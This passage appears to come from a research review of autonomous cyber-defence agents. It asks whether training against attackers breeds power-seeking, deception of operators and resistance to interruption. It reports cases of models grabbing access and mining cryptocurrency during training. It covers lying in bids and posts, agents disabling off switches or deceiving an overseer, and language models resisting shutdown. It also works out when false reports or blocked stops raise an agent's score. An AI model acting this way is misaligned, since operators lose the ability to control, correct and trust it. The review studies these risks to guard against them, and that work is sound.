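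*SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) measured how language models behave when they do have this freedom. The researchers gave seven models administrator tasks on a Linux system, with up to 25 turns per task. Each task had a harmless solution, but taking extra power could seem useful. For example, a model asked to configure remote login might also add its own key to the list that grants full control. The researchers first worked out the minimum access each task required and counted only access beyond that.

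Across 2,800 tasks, the corrected rate of power-seeking ranged from 0 to about 5 per cent, depending on the model. The test detected power-seeking every time the researchers explicitly prompted for it, so it probably does not miss obvious cases. Even a low rate could matter in regular use. If a defender took excess power in 5 per cent of incidents, independently each time, it would have a 92 per cent chance of doing so at least once in 50 incidents. However, these models faced no attacker, so the results do not show what competitive training would add.

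### Resource grabbing without an opponent

The most striking first-hand report also involves no opponent. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes how a team at Alibaba used reinforcement learning to train ROME, a language model that writes code and uses software tools. The company's firewall flagged suspicious traffic from the training servers, and the team matched the alerts to episodes in which the model was running code. The model had opened a hidden connection from a cloud server to an outside address and used the team's graphics processors to mine cryptocurrency. Neither action was requested in the tasks or needed to complete them.

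This shows that a model can misuse resources during reinforcement learning without a rival to beat. The cause is less clear. The team calls the actions "instrumental side effects", but mining cryptocurrency would not obviously help a model pass a coding test. The model may have learned the behaviour from its earlier training on text and code, then repeated it by chance while trying out commands. To find out whether reinforcement learning made it more likely, researchers would have to run the same tasks on the model from before that stage.

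Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) made this kind of comparison for OLMo-3, an open language model, in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*. They tested 16 saved versions on 76 questions about behaviour such as hacking systems, running copies of the model and evading shutdown. The reinforcement learning stage rewarded answers that software could check, such as solutions to maths and coding problems, and involved no opponent.

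| Version of OLMo-3 | Answers showing instrumental reasoning |
|---|---|
| After training on example answers | 25.0% |
| After training on preferred answers | 38.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 22.4% |
| Final version | 11.8% |

Much of the increase came before reinforcement learning began, and more reinforcement learning eventually reversed it. The test scores what the model writes, not what it does with real tools. The two language models that judged the answers agreed only 55 per cent of the time at step 200, so the exact peak is doubtful. The lower final rate is still good evidence that reinforcement learning does not always make such answers more common.

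Competition is therefore not necessary for resource grabbing, and these studies cannot show how much it contributes. Researchers could measure this by training three copies of a language-model defender with the same tools, prompt, reward and amount of practice. One copy would repair random faults, another would face a scripted attacker, and the third would face an attacker that learns. The researchers would then give all three the same test incidents and count the access rights each still held afterward. If the third copy held many more than the second, the learning opponent would be a likely cause. If all three held too many, the reward or the model's earlier training would be a more likely cause.

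### Administrator rights on ten hosts

Suppose an operator asks a language-model defender to protect a payroll server. During an alert, the defender takes administrator rights on the server and nine other hosts. This may be prudent if an attacker could use the other hosts to reach the server, even though it looks excessive.

Suppose the attacker has stolen a password that works on all nine hosts, and each host has an independent 5 per cent chance of giving the attacker a way to the server in the next hour. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95⁹, or 37 per cent. If the defender needs administrator rights to change the password on each host, and no less intrusive response would work, it needs access to all ten machines, including the server. If only two of the nine hosts can connect to the server, the risk falls to about 10 per cent and the defender needs rights on three machines. Azarm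 and colleagues measure excess against the minimum the task requires, so a defender with rights on all ten machines would then have an excess of seven.

A tester can learn more by changing the situation and repeating the test.

| Situation | Evidence of prudence | Evidence of grabbing |
|---|---|---|
| Only two of the nine hosts can reach the server | Takes rights on three machines | Still takes rights on ten |
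| One firewall rule would close every route | Uses the rule | Takes the rights anyway |
| The operator offers rights that expire after an hour | Uses them | Also creates a permanent account |
| The attacker has gone and the passwords are new | Gives the rights back | Keeps those that could help with later tasks |

In these tests, the defender needs an accurate map of the network. Without one, it might take rights on all ten machines because it does not know which ones matter. It also needs to know what its operator allows. If the operator has limited it to the payroll server, the stolen password is a good reason to request wider access, but not to take it without permission.

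If the defender still takes too much access, the tester should check whether its training reward included a penalty for holding access. Without one, taking rights on ten machines as a precaution would not have lowered its score. If the defender kept taking too much after retraining with a penalty, even though this now lowered its score, that would be stronger evidence of a disposition to grab resources.

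## Deceiving attackers and deceiving operators

Operators rarely want a defender to take more access than it needs, but they do want it to deceive intruders. *Incorporating Deception into CyberBattleSim for Autonomous Defense* (2021) describes deception as a way to delay, deter and disrupt attackers already inside a network, and notes that many companies sell products based on it. The risk is that a defender also deceives its operators.

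### How decoys work and why they pay

*Optimal Defender Strategies for CAGE-2 using Causal Modeling and Tree Search* (2024) lists the decoys available in CAGE 2, which include a fake mail server and a remote-login server with a weak password.

Suppose a server has one real weakness and three decoys, and the attacker picks among the four at random without remembering which it has tried. The attacker then needs four attempts on average instead of one. If each attempt takes one step, the decoys delay the intrusion by three steps. Under the CAGE 2 penalties, that delay saves the defender about 3 points, and deploying the decoys incurs no penalty.

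In CAGE 4, an exploit takes the attacker four steps. According to TTCP, an exploit that hits a decoy fails automatically and alerts the defender. This alert is unusually reliable because simulated users never touch decoys, so they can't set it off by accident. Their ordinary activity sets off a false alert of another kind 1 per cent of the time, so a defender looking after 16 machines with constantly active users would see about 80 false alerts in a 500-step game.

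The attacker can probe a machine for decoys, but the probe misses them half the time and wrongly reports one on 10 per cent of machines that have none. If 30 per cent of machines have decoys and a probe finds nothing, the chance that the machine has one falls only to 19 per cent. Probing takes two steps and catches half the decoys, each of which would have wasted four steps, so even if every machine had a decoy, the probe would save only as much time as it took. An attacker that learns would therefore have reason to probe only if the alerts were getting it evicted.

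Bates and colleagues found that decoys could be very effective in Yawning Titan. On the 50-machine network, 23 of the 25 defenders that moved first and trained on the clean-network reward prevented every intrusion. The attacker could only attack or do nothing, so it could not look for decoys.

A CAGE 4 defender learns only where and when to place a decoy, because the simulator chooses the decoy's type at random. The defender therefore doesn't learn to invent a convincing lie. A language model could also write a decoy's contents, such as fake emails or a fake password file. Training the model against an attacker that learned to spot fakes would favour more convincing fakes.

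In November 2021, three months after CAGE 1 opened, the organisers released an extended version in which the blue agent could use an action called Misinform. DSTG's announcement does not define the action, which may have been a forerunner of the decoys in CAGE 2. The name is not evidence that defenders could mislead users or operators, because that depends on whom the action affected.

### Who else a defender could mislead

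Training can directly reward a defender for deceiving a target only if the game includes that target, the defender can reach it, and misleading it raises the defender's score.

| Target | In the CAGE games? | Way to mislead it | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Yes | Decoys | Raises it by preventing or delaying intrusions |
| Users | Yes, in simplified form | None, since simulated users do not touch decoys | None |
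| Operator | No | None | None |

The simulated users are very simple. *Beyond CAGE* (2022) describes the one in CAGE 2 as a source of activity and false alarms. An employee on a real network, by contrast, could easily mistake a decoy for a real system and, for example, save work to a fake file share.

Suppose the fake share has a 1 per cent chance each day of stopping an intruder who would otherwise do 50 points of harm, so it prevents 0.5 points of harm per day on average. If an employee loses 2 points' worth of work in it every other day, it causes 1 point of harm per day, and the company would be better off without it. A defender trained in CAGE 4 has had no chance to learn that a fake share can do more harm than it prevents.

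That defender would be misleading employees by accident. It would be more worrying if the defender saw that employees were using the share and kept it running because their activity made it more convincing to intruders.

A CAGE defender cannot lie to its operator, because none of its actions sends the operator a statement. It could still leave a false impression, since restoring a machine may erase the traces an investigator needs. But the false impression would not raise its score, which does not depend on what the operator believes.

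A language-model defender that writes incident reports could lie in them. The language-model defender that Castro and colleagues tested already gave a written reason for each action, although the reason did not affect its score. With more freedom, a defender could write that it had contained an attack when its own logs showed that the attacker was still active.

Deceiving an intruder can also deceive the operator. If an intruder is reading the company's incident channel, a defender might post there that it has found nothing while it prepares to evict the intruder, and the operator would read the same false message. A trustworthy defender would tell the operator the truth through a channel the intruder cannot read. It would also give the operator a list of its decoys so that staff did not mistake them for real services.

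### When a false report earns reward

Training can encourage an agent to write false reports if its reward depends on how an operator or another model grades them. If the reward comes only from the simulator's record of the attack, a false report gains the agent nothing.

Suppose the defender loses L points for admitting a breach and nothing for a lie that goes unnoticed. An audit catches a false report with probability d, and the defender then loses L plus a further penalty P. Lying gives the higher expected score if

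d(L + P) < L, or d < L / (L + P)

With L at 20 and P at 30, lying pays if the audit catches fewer than 40 per cent of false reports.

A stronger attacker does not change this threshold, but it causes more breaches that the defender could hide. If the audit catches 30 per cent of false reports, each lie raises the expected score by 5 points. A defender that suffers 2 breaches in 100 incidents can expect to gain 10 points by hiding them all. If a better attacker causes 20 breaches, the expected gain rises to 100 points. Training against attackers could therefore strengthen the incentive to deceive the operator, even if the defender had never used a decoy.

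### Models trained to win over an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) studied similar incentives outside cyber security. They trained two small open language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, election campaign statements and social media posts. The models worked from real product descriptions, candidate biographies and news articles, and were instructed to be truthful.

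For each item, the model wrote two versions, and 20 people simulated by GPT-4o-mini chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model to imitate the version most of them preferred. In a second method, they also trained it to predict the simulated people's comments. Each task had 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing.

GPT-4o then compared each message with its source and flagged problems. The table gives the percentage of messages it flagged. The two figures after training are for the first and second methods.

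| Problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | 0.91 | 1.43 / 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.41 / 2.60 |
| Disinformation in elections | 5.70 | 6.97 / 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 / 6.41 |
| Populism in elections | 26.69 | 30.01 / 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.45 / 24.97 |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.66 | 3.97 / 4.79 | 7.78 | 6.64 / 5.53 |
| Encouraging harmful behaviour | 1.60 | 1.69 / 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.24 / 1.37 |

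The rate rose in nine of the ten combinations of model and problem. The exception was disinformation in Llama's social media posts.

Some of the increases are small in absolute terms. Qwen's misrepresentation rate rose by 57 per cent under the first method, but that is only about 5 more pitches out of 1,024. Populism need not involve deception. The strongest evidence of increased deception is in Qwen's social media posts, where the number flagged rose from about 17 to 49 under the second method.

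Human checkers agreed with GPT-4o on 18 of 20 examples for four of the problems and on 16 of 20 for harmful encouragement, so the flags seem fairly reliable. El and Zou ran the judge three times on the messages, but that does not show how much the results would vary if they trained the models again.

The pattern was weaker with a different audience. When El and Zou described the simulated people by age, income and similar facts instead of biographies, the rates rose in 13 of 20 comparisons, against 18 of 20 with the original audience. Both counts treat the two training methods separately. Misrepresentation and populism increased in every comparison with both audiences.

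It is also unclear how much the false claims helped the models win. Under the first method, Qwen's pitches beat those of the untrained model only 50.08 per cent of the time, even though misrepresentation increased. Llama's social media posts won more often after training but contained less disinformation. The headline result for sales, a 6.3 per cent gain alongside a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, combines Llama's gain under one method with its rise in deception under the other.

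Perhaps the audience preferred specific, confident writing and the models made up details to supply it. For example, a trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description did not mention the material. A defender trained to write reports that sound competent could likewise blame a breach on a cause it had never confirmed.

### Bidders that rewrite their own instructions

In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) had six leading 2025 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, bid for contracts. In each of 50 scenarios, two bidders had private facts about their skills, prices and deadlines. In one, a client wanted a website within 14 days for at most $5,000. One bidder could meet the budget but needed 21 days, while the other could finish in 10 days but charged at least $6,500. Either bidder could appear to meet both requirements by lying.

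GPT-4o played the client, who saw only what the bidders said. It also played an auditor, who compared the bidders' claims with the private facts. Two human experts checked 50 sessions and mostly agreed with the auditor.

After a session, a model read the result, reflected on it and rewrote its own instructions, and it did this only once. The researchers did not train any weights, despite the word "evolving" in the title. The experiment is therefore evidence about how these models respond to feedback in a prompt, and it cannot show that repeated training gives a model a lasting tendency to deceive.

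The table gives averages over the six models when the prompt did not mention deception.

| | Before rewriting | After rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with at least one false claim | 88% | 94% |
| False claims per session | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| Sessions won | 6% | 37% |

The models were already lying in most sessions, so the rewriting could not have increased the rate much. The false claims probably came largely from the models' earlier training and a prompt that told them to persuade the client.

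The increase in wins is hard to trust. The "before" figures come from sessions in which each bidder made a single statement. The client had to choose one of the two bidders, yet none of the models won more than 10 per cent of these sessions in either position. The measures of deception also conflict. With one statement per session, the share of sessions containing a false claim should equal the share of statements containing one, but for Qwen the figures are 88 per cent of sessions and 52 per cent of statements.

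Ying and colleagues also told three of the models, which had permission to deceive, to rewrite their instructions with honesty in mind. Across 10 scenarios, Gemini won every session, but the auditor counted more than five false claims per session from Gemini and Kimi, compared with about 3.7 when the models rewrote their instructions without guidance. An operator could not rely on a defender to be honest just because it had been told to compete honestly.

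### From winning an audience to defending a network

In both studies, the models misled an audience that decided who won. In cyber defence, that role belongs to an operator who grades reports rather than to the attacker. The results are a good reason to avoid rewarding a defender for reports that merely please the operator. They are less useful for predicting how a CAGE defender will behave, because no audience decides its score.

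Neither study tests whether practice at deceiving an enemy makes a model more likely to deceive its own side. In El and Zou's training, each model competed against its own second draft, so it had no enemy to mislead. The closest result comes from Ying and colleagues, who reused strategies from one bidding scenario in nine others. Strategies written with encouragement to deceive won every new session for Gemini and Qwen, while Qwen's honesty-guided strategy won 67 per cent. But the target was always a client, so this is evidence only that a strategy for deceiving one client can also work on others.

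A language-model defender trained to use decoys could learn the goal of misleading intruders or the goal of saying whatever helps the defence. Both earn the same reward if the training game never requires an honest report. The second goal could lead the defender to hide a failure when it expects the operator to respond by taking it offline. This possibility is worth taking seriously because fine-tuning on narrow, unsafe examples can make language models misbehave more widely. But a model may easily learn to treat intruders and operators differently, especially if its training includes honest reports to operators alongside decoys for intruders.

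Researchers could test this by training two copies of a language-model defender on the same incidents. One copy could plant decoys and false messages for the attacker, and the other would have only ordinary tools. Neither would earn reward for its reports. The researchers would then ask both copies to report on incidents they had handled badly, and compare the reports with the simulator's record.

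The comparison needs the ordinary copy as a baseline because Ying and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which language models hid intentions or failures from users or supervisors. It would also need many reports. If 2 per cent of one copy's reports hid a failure and 4 per cent of the other's did, the researchers would need about 1,100 reports from each copy to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. They could then repeat the experiment with an attacker that learns to recognise decoys, to see whether a stronger opponent makes the difference larger.

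## Resistance to interruption

No CAGE game has an operator, so researchers can't use these games to test whether a defender resists one. But the defenders in CAGE 3 often lose control of their drones. On each step there is a 5 per cent chance that malware activates on a random drone and replaces the blue agent there, or about 25 times in a 500-step game. Each removal tends to lower the team's score, so training can reward a defender for staying in control, and a defender that learns to do this could also resist an operator.

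### Eviction in CAGE 3

A defender cannot stop malware that activates in its own drone's firmware, but it can stop an infection that spreads from a neighbouring drone. In that case, the intruder starts with limited access and takes full control one step later, so the defender has one step to remove it. In the experiments by Hicks and colleagues, a script that tried to remove intruders on every step averaged −7,396.8 points, about 900 points better than a defender that did nothing. The gain came from messages that got through, so keeping control of drones raises the reward only because it keeps the network working.

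The policy cannot tell whether an attacker has evicted it or an operator has stopped it. Its observation includes its last action, its block list, signs of malicious activity, the positions of nearby drones and the number of sessions running on them. It does not include orders from an operator.

The best defence that Hicks and colleagues wrote by hand could undo an operator's order to pause a defender. Every healthy drone broadcasts its identity on each step, and when one falls silent, its neighbours treat this as a sign that malware has replaced the defender and try to retake the drone. A drone whose defender was paused would also fall silent, so its neighbours would use RetakeControl on it, which might restart the defender. The researchers also trained neural networks to play alongside this script, and gave them an input that marks silent neighbours as needing repair. Those networks would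 get the same signal for a paused drone as for an infected one.

A special "paused by the operator" message could solve this, but only if malware could not fake it. The protocol leaves 5 of its 16 message bits unused, enough for 32 codes, so malware that tried a new code on every step would find the right one within 32 steps.

### When preventing a stop pays

An act that prevents a removal raises the expected score if

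p × (V_control − V_removed) > c

Here p is the probability that the act prevents a removal, V_control is the defender's expected score from then on if it stays in control, V_removed is its expected score from then on if it loses control, and c is the number of points the defender loses by acting.

Suppose a defender expects to lose another 20 points if it stays in control and another 60 if an intruder removes it, a difference of 40. Intruders have a 10 per cent chance of removing it. If training includes operator stops, these also have a 10 per cent chance of occurring, and they never coincide with removal by an intruder. The defender can guard against intruders, its operator or both, and it loses 2 points for each kind of guard. The table shows the expected gain from each option.

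| Operator stops in training | Guard against intruders | Guard against the operator | Guard against both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | +2 | −2 | +2 |
| Present, penalised like evictions | +2 | +2 | +6 |
| Present, neutral for the score | +2 | −2 | +2 |

If the operator never stops the defender during training, training does not specifically reward resisting the operator. But a defender that blocks interference from anyone receives as much reward as one that blocks only intruders, so training does not favor the harmless behavior. The operator might discover which behavior the defender learned only when trying to stop it.

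Penalising the defender for being paused in the same way as for being evicted by the attacker is clearly the worst arrangement, and it is easy to choose by accident. A designer does so by adding a pause button to the simulator without changing the reward, because the attacker keeps causing damage while the defender is idle, and that damage lowers the defender's reward.

Making stops neutral removes the defender's reason to resist the operator but leaves the last column the same as when there were no stops. To favour the narrower guard, the designer can also deduct points for each stop the defender blocks. If guarding against intruders alone lowers the score by 3 points instead of 2, because the defender has to check who is giving the order, the deduction must exceed 10 points per blocked stop.

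Neutrality is also hard to achieve. One approach is to give the defender bonus points each time it is stopped, to offset the points it loses. *Enter the Matrix* (2017) points out that too small a bonus leaves the agent's best choice unchanged, while too large a bonus gives it an incentive to be stopped. A fixed bonus of 40 points would offset the loss in the example above. During a severe attack, when the defender loses 100 points by losing control, it would still be 60 points worse off and have reason to resist. On a quiet night, when it loses 5, it would gain 35 points by getting itself stopped.

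*Enter the Matrix* also explains how an agent can learn to avoid being stopped without knowing that a stop button exists. If the agent happens to lock a door and the operator cannot reach the button, the trial lasts longer and the agent earns more reward, which reinforces locking the door. The paper proposes moving the agent into a simulation when the operator interrupts it, so that it keeps collecting reward there. This would suit defensive cyber agents, which mostly train in simulators already.

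An attacker that learns adds a further problem, because it could discover that forging stop orders is an easy way to disable the defence. Let f be the share of stop orders that are forged, L the loss from obeying a forged one, and K the penalty for ignoring a genuine one. If the defender can't tell them apart and genuine stops are otherwise neutral, obeying gives the higher expected score only if

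(1 − f)K > fL

With L at 40, the penalty must exceed 10 points to keep the defender obedient when a fifth of the orders are forged, and 160 when four-fifths are. A penalty large enough for training against a scripted attacker could therefore be too small against an attacker that had learned to forge orders. This is the clearest way self-play could create resistance to interruption, but it is an inference, because the CAGE games have no orders to forge. The remedy is authentication, which lowers f, and it has to be part of the training game as well as the real network.

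### Learning as if nobody will interrupt

Another approach is to change how the agent learns so that interruptions don't affect what it learns. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong (2016) model an interruption as temporarily replacing the agent's policy with one the operator has chosen, such as standing still. The agent is safely interruptible if, after many interruptions, its own policy still approaches the one that would be best without further interruptions.

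Whether an agent meets this definition depends on how it estimates the value of an action. Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard algorithms, both keep a table of estimates, written Q(s, a) for action a in state s. After each step they move the estimate towards a target, where s′ is the next state:

Q-learning target = reward + γ × (highest Q available in s′)

Sarsa target = reward + γ × (Q of the action actually taken in s′)

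If an operator forces a poor action in s′, this lowers Sarsa's update target for the action that led there. Q-learning calculates its target from the action with the highest estimated value in s′, so the forced action does not affect it.

Orseau and Armstrong give a small example with γ = 0.5. The agent can do a steady job that earns 0.9 per step, where nobody interrupts it. It can also switch to a job that earns 1 per step, where an operator may send it back to the start with no reward for that step. Without interruptions the second job is better. If the operator interrupts half the time, the estimates settle at these values:

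| Algorithm | Steady job | Better-paid job |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 1.90 | 2.00 |
| Sarsa | 1.80 | 1.63 |

Sarsa learns to stay where the operator cannot interrupt it. A simple modification, Safe Sarsa, fixes this by computing the target with an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the one the operator forced. Its estimates then converge to the same values as Q-learning's.

The proofs assume a finite number of states, each reachable from every other, and an agent that keeps trying every action in every state. Constant interruptions would prevent this exploration, so while it is learning, the agent must sometimes disregard an order to stop. Under one schedule the theorem allows, the agent could still disregard about 7 per cent of these orders after a million steps. That is harmless in a simulator but unacceptable in a defender that keeps learning on a live network.

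The problem arises only while an agent is learning. Orseau and Armstrong note that a designer can train an agent without interruptions and add them once its policy is fixed. Most CAGE defenders have fixed policies after training, so an operator could interrupt them without teaching them to resist.

For a cyber defender, though, safe interruptibility removes only the incentive to resist interruption that comes from operator stops. It requires the agent to behave as if no operator will interrupt it, but the agent may still expect intruders to evict it. If the best way to keep intruders out also keeps the operator out, a safely interruptible defender will learn to do that.

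Orseau and Armstrong also leave scheduled interruptions unsolved. If an operator pauses a defender for maintenance every night at 2 a.m., the defender should finish or hand over its work beforehand, but an agent that behaves as if the pause will never come can't prepare for it.

### What remains open for PPO

Many CAGE defenders learn with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Hicks and colleagues credit with top performances in the first two challenges. PPO adjusts the probabilities of actions directly, and Orseau and Armstrong say it is unclear whether such methods are easy to make safely interruptible.

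The closest experimental evidence concerns A2C, a related algorithm. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) describes an agent in a small simulated warehouse that earned 50 points for reaching a goal and lost 1 point per step. The agent had to cross a tile where, half the time, an interruption held it in place until step 100. It could disable the interruption by taking a longer route over a button.

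The agent had a strong incentive to press the button. If the direct route takes 10 steps, reaching the goal scores 40 and an interruption scores −100, so pressing the button gains 0.5 × 140 = 70 points on average, minus a few for the detour. A2C learned to press it. Rainbow, a descendant of Q-learning, did not, but only after the researchers had changed its code so that it learned from the action the interruption forced on it rather than the one it had proposed. A theoretical guarantee can therefore fail if a program records the wrong action during an interruption.

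Leike and colleagues attributed the difference to whether an algorithm learns the value of the policy it is following (on-policy, like A2C and Sarsa) or of the best policy it could follow (off-policy, like Q-learning). *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) showed that whether an agent presses the button depends on the exact quantity its algorithm optimises, and that the on-policy/off-policy distinction does not predict it.

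They tested four algorithms in the warehouse and in a game about oversight. In the game, the agent chose between a real task and a simulated one, and either worked honestly or exploited a flaw in the reward. Honest work earned 2 points on the real task and 0 in simulation, and exploiting the flaw added 1 point to either. When the agent chose the real task, an overseer first ran its policy in simulation. If the policy exploited the flaw there, the overseer aborted the real task and the agent lost 3 points.

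| Algorithm | Type | Disabled the off switch? | In the oversight game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Off-policy | No | Exploited the flaw everywhere, so the overseer stopped it |
| Virtual Sarsa (like Safe Sarsa) | On-policy | No | Same as Q-learning |
| Empirical Sarsa (the usual version) | On-policy | Yes | Avoided the overseer by choosing the simulated task |
| Evolution strategy | On-policy | Yes | Worked honestly in simulation and exploited the flaw in the real task |

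The evolution strategy scored highest because it had learned to deceive the overseer. Langlois and Everitt call Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa arguably preferable despite their low scores, since they make the flaw in the reward obvious. Their analysis applies to any method that judges a whole policy only by its total reward, including the evolutionary algorithms that Hemberg and colleagues used to train both sides in CAGE 4. If researchers added a stop button to such an experiment, the evolved defenders would probably take it into account.

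Langlois and Everitt did not test PPO. PPO evaluates an action partly by the rewards that followed it, so if a stop cuts those rewards, PPO will probably make the actions that led to the stop less likely, as A2C did. A designer could try ending the training record at the stop and adding an estimate of what the defender would have earned by carrying on. This would probably weaken the incentive to avoid being stopped, but it depends on the estimate being accurate. Orseau and Armstrong warn that deleting the interrupted games can also bias learning, so that is not a safe alternative.

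### Teams of defenders

When several agents learn together, each can also learn from interruptions of the others. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, sometimes takes over and brakes, which slows both cars down. He is afraid to brake when Bob's car is close behind, so Bob's car learns to follow too closely, and Adam can no longer use his brake safely even though it still works.

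The usual definition of safe interruptibility does not work for a group of learning agents, because the best policy for one agent depends on what the others do. El Mhamdi and colleagues instead require that interruptions leave each learning update unchanged, given the state and action, and that the agents still explore everything. Q-learning can meet this requirement if the agents observe everyone's actions and learn the value of each combination, but not if they observe only their own. For example, suppose two agents each choose 0 or 1 and earn a point when their choices match, and an operator keeps forcing one of them to choose 1. The other agent, which cannot observe the interruptions, rarely earns a point for choosing 0 and learns to avoid it.

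The proposed solution is to tell every agent when any agent in the group is interrupted, and to discard that step from training. This could waste a lot of data. If an operator pauses each defender on 2 per cent of steps, independently of the others, the five defenders in CAGE 4 would discard about 10 per cent of their steps, and the 18 drones in CAGE 3 about 30 per cent. One of the paper's reviewers for the NeurIPS conference called the discarding "overly strong", and the reviews also asked for experiments.

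CAGE violates several of the paper's assumptions. The proofs require agents that observe the whole state of the game and store their estimates in a table, whereas CAGE defenders see only part of the network and mostly use neural networks, which El Mhamdi and colleagues leave to future work. A defender also can't normally see the attacker's actions, and the methods the paper suggests for opponents require each side to know the other's value estimates. A simulator could provide this information during training, but a real attacker would not.

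Discarding interrupted steps also has a drawback when the defender plays against an attacker that learns. Such an attacker would naturally strike while the operator has paused the defender. If both sides discard those steps, the attacker does not learn to exploit a pause directly, and the defender gets no practice at recovering from one.

### The off-switch game

These methods all try to keep an agent from learning about interruptions. A different proposal, which Leike and colleagues attribute to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, is to make the agent uncertain about what its operator wants. The agent then has a reason to let the operator stop it, because the operator's decision to do so is evidence that its plan was bad.

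In the off-switch game, an agent can carry out a plan, give it up, or propose it and let a human decide. Let u be the plan's true value to the human, which the agent does not know. A human who knows u and chooses rationally allows the plan only when u is positive, so

value of asking = average of max(u, 0)

This is never less than the value of acting at once, which is the average of u, or the value of giving up, which is 0.

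Suppose a defender is about to take a mail server offline. Doing so prevents 10 points of harm if it is the right response and causes 20 if it is wrong. The table compares acting at once, asking an operator who is always right, and asking one who makes the wrong choice a quarter of the time.

| Defender's confidence that the plan is right | Act at once | Ask a perfect operator | Ask an operator who errs 25% of the time |
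|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2.0 | 6.0 | 2.5 |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 6.9 |

A defender that is 60 per cent confident should ask even a fallible operator. At 95 per cent, it should ask a perfect operator but act without asking a fallible one. So the argument for deference depends on how reliable the operator is and how unsure the defender is.

It also assumes that asking takes no time. At 95 per cent confidence, a perfect operator improves the result by only 1 point, so a delay that lowers the result by more than that would remove the reason to ask. Delay does more harm against a faster attacker, which could weaken a defender's reason to defer even if the operator is just as reliable as before.

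The most serious objection is that a defender can be confident and wrong. Suppose a company has to preserve evidence on the mail server for a court case, but the defender's model of what its operator might want leaves this out. More experience could make the defender surer of its plan without revealing the mistake, and it would stop deferring when the operator most needed to overrule it. The argument doesn't apply to CAGE defenders in any case, because they learn to maximise a fixed reward and have no uncertainty about what an operator wants.

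### Language models and shutdown

Language models can understand a shutdown order without any practice in a game, so researchers can test them directly. The most discussed experiment appears in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026). *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes the design. The models worked through a series of questions, and partway through they received a warning that asking for the next question would shut them down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later questions.

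Schlatter and colleagues conclude that resistance may arise in some leading models in some situations, and may be difficult to eliminate. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* accepts that the results suggest some current models resist in some situations, but argues that most of the results for twelve of the models could count as evidence against widespread resistance. It also distinguishes the modest claim about some current models from the much stronger claim that future systems will resist shutdown when their actions would lead to an existential catastrophe. The modest claim is enough to concern an operator of a cyber defender, because a single model that ignores a stop order during an outage can do considerable damage.

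The clarity of the order also matters. If a model has instructions to finish a task and then learns that continuing will shut it down, it may treat the shutdown as an obstacle rather than an instruction. If it stops resisting once its operator says plainly that the shutdown takes priority, it had probably misjudged which instruction mattered more. That explanation is much weaker if the model keeps resisting.

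The experiment's title suggests that unfinished work triggers the resistance, which fits the incentive inequality. A model that has learned to complete tasks has an incentive not to stop halfway, whether or not it values its own survival. Network defence is never finished, because there is always another alert to investigate, so a model that readily accepts shutdown between tasks might resist it as a defender.

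*ShutdownMod* (2026) aims to turn any recorded run of an agent into a shutdown evaluation, which would let researchers test models during many kinds of work. None of these studies shows how training against an attacker would affect resistance to interruption, because the models in the question-answering experiment had no opponent.

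## Whether behaviour learned in the game carries over to other settings

A defender that restores too many machines in a simulator has a risky disposition only if it also does so in other settings. Researchers can check this for small neural networks by changing the computer network or the attacker without retraining the policy. In language models, training on one narrow task can also change behaviour on tasks that seem unrelated.

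### The same network with different labels

*Beyond CAGE* describes a 2022 test in which researchers at Apple trained six defenders for CAGE 2, then ran them on three altered networks. Two of the alterations kept the network's structure and only swapped machines, along with their operating systems. The third gave the attacker extra routes from the user machines to the servers. The table shows the results for the best defender, an ensemble of 37 small neural networks that vote on each action. The points are totals over two attackers and three game lengths.

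| Network | Points lost | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 57.1 | – |
| Four user machines swapped | 166.2 | 191% |
| Two servers swapped | 172.3 | 202% |
| Extra routes for the attacker | 71.2 | 25% |

The swaps did so much damage because each position in the defender's observation stands for one particular machine. For example, the policy had learned facts about the machine in position 7 and kept applying them after a different machine moved there. The decoys it had learned to place also stopped working, since each type of decoy suits only certain operating systems. The researchers consider the extra routes the most realistic change, because a company usually knows which machine is which but may not know every path between them.

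A different design largely removes the problem with labels. In *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, King, Bowman and Huang (2025) gave the defender a graph with machines as nodes and connections as edges. The policy applies the same learned rule to every node, so the order of the nodes doesn't matter. Shuffling every machine in CAGE 2 changed these defenders' scores by less than 2 per cent. A version that read the same graph as a fixed list went from losing 57 points to losing 1,951, about as many as a defender that acts at random loses.

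The graph-based defenders also coped well when the researchers added or removed a single machine, but they struggled when eight new users joined the network. *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks* (Dudman, 2025) uses similar graph layers in CAGE 4 so that one defender can protect networks of different sizes without retraining.

A bad habit learned on one network may cause more harm on another, or it may stay hidden there. Suppose a defender has learned to restore machine 7 whenever alerts appear on machines 3 and 4, because the scripted attacker always took that route and machine 7 was a little-used test server. On a new network, machine 7 might be the payroll server, and the defender would needlessly take payroll offline. On a different network, where machines 3 and 4 rarely raise alerts, the habit would rarely show, and a tester who tried only that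 network would wrongly conclude that the defender was safe.

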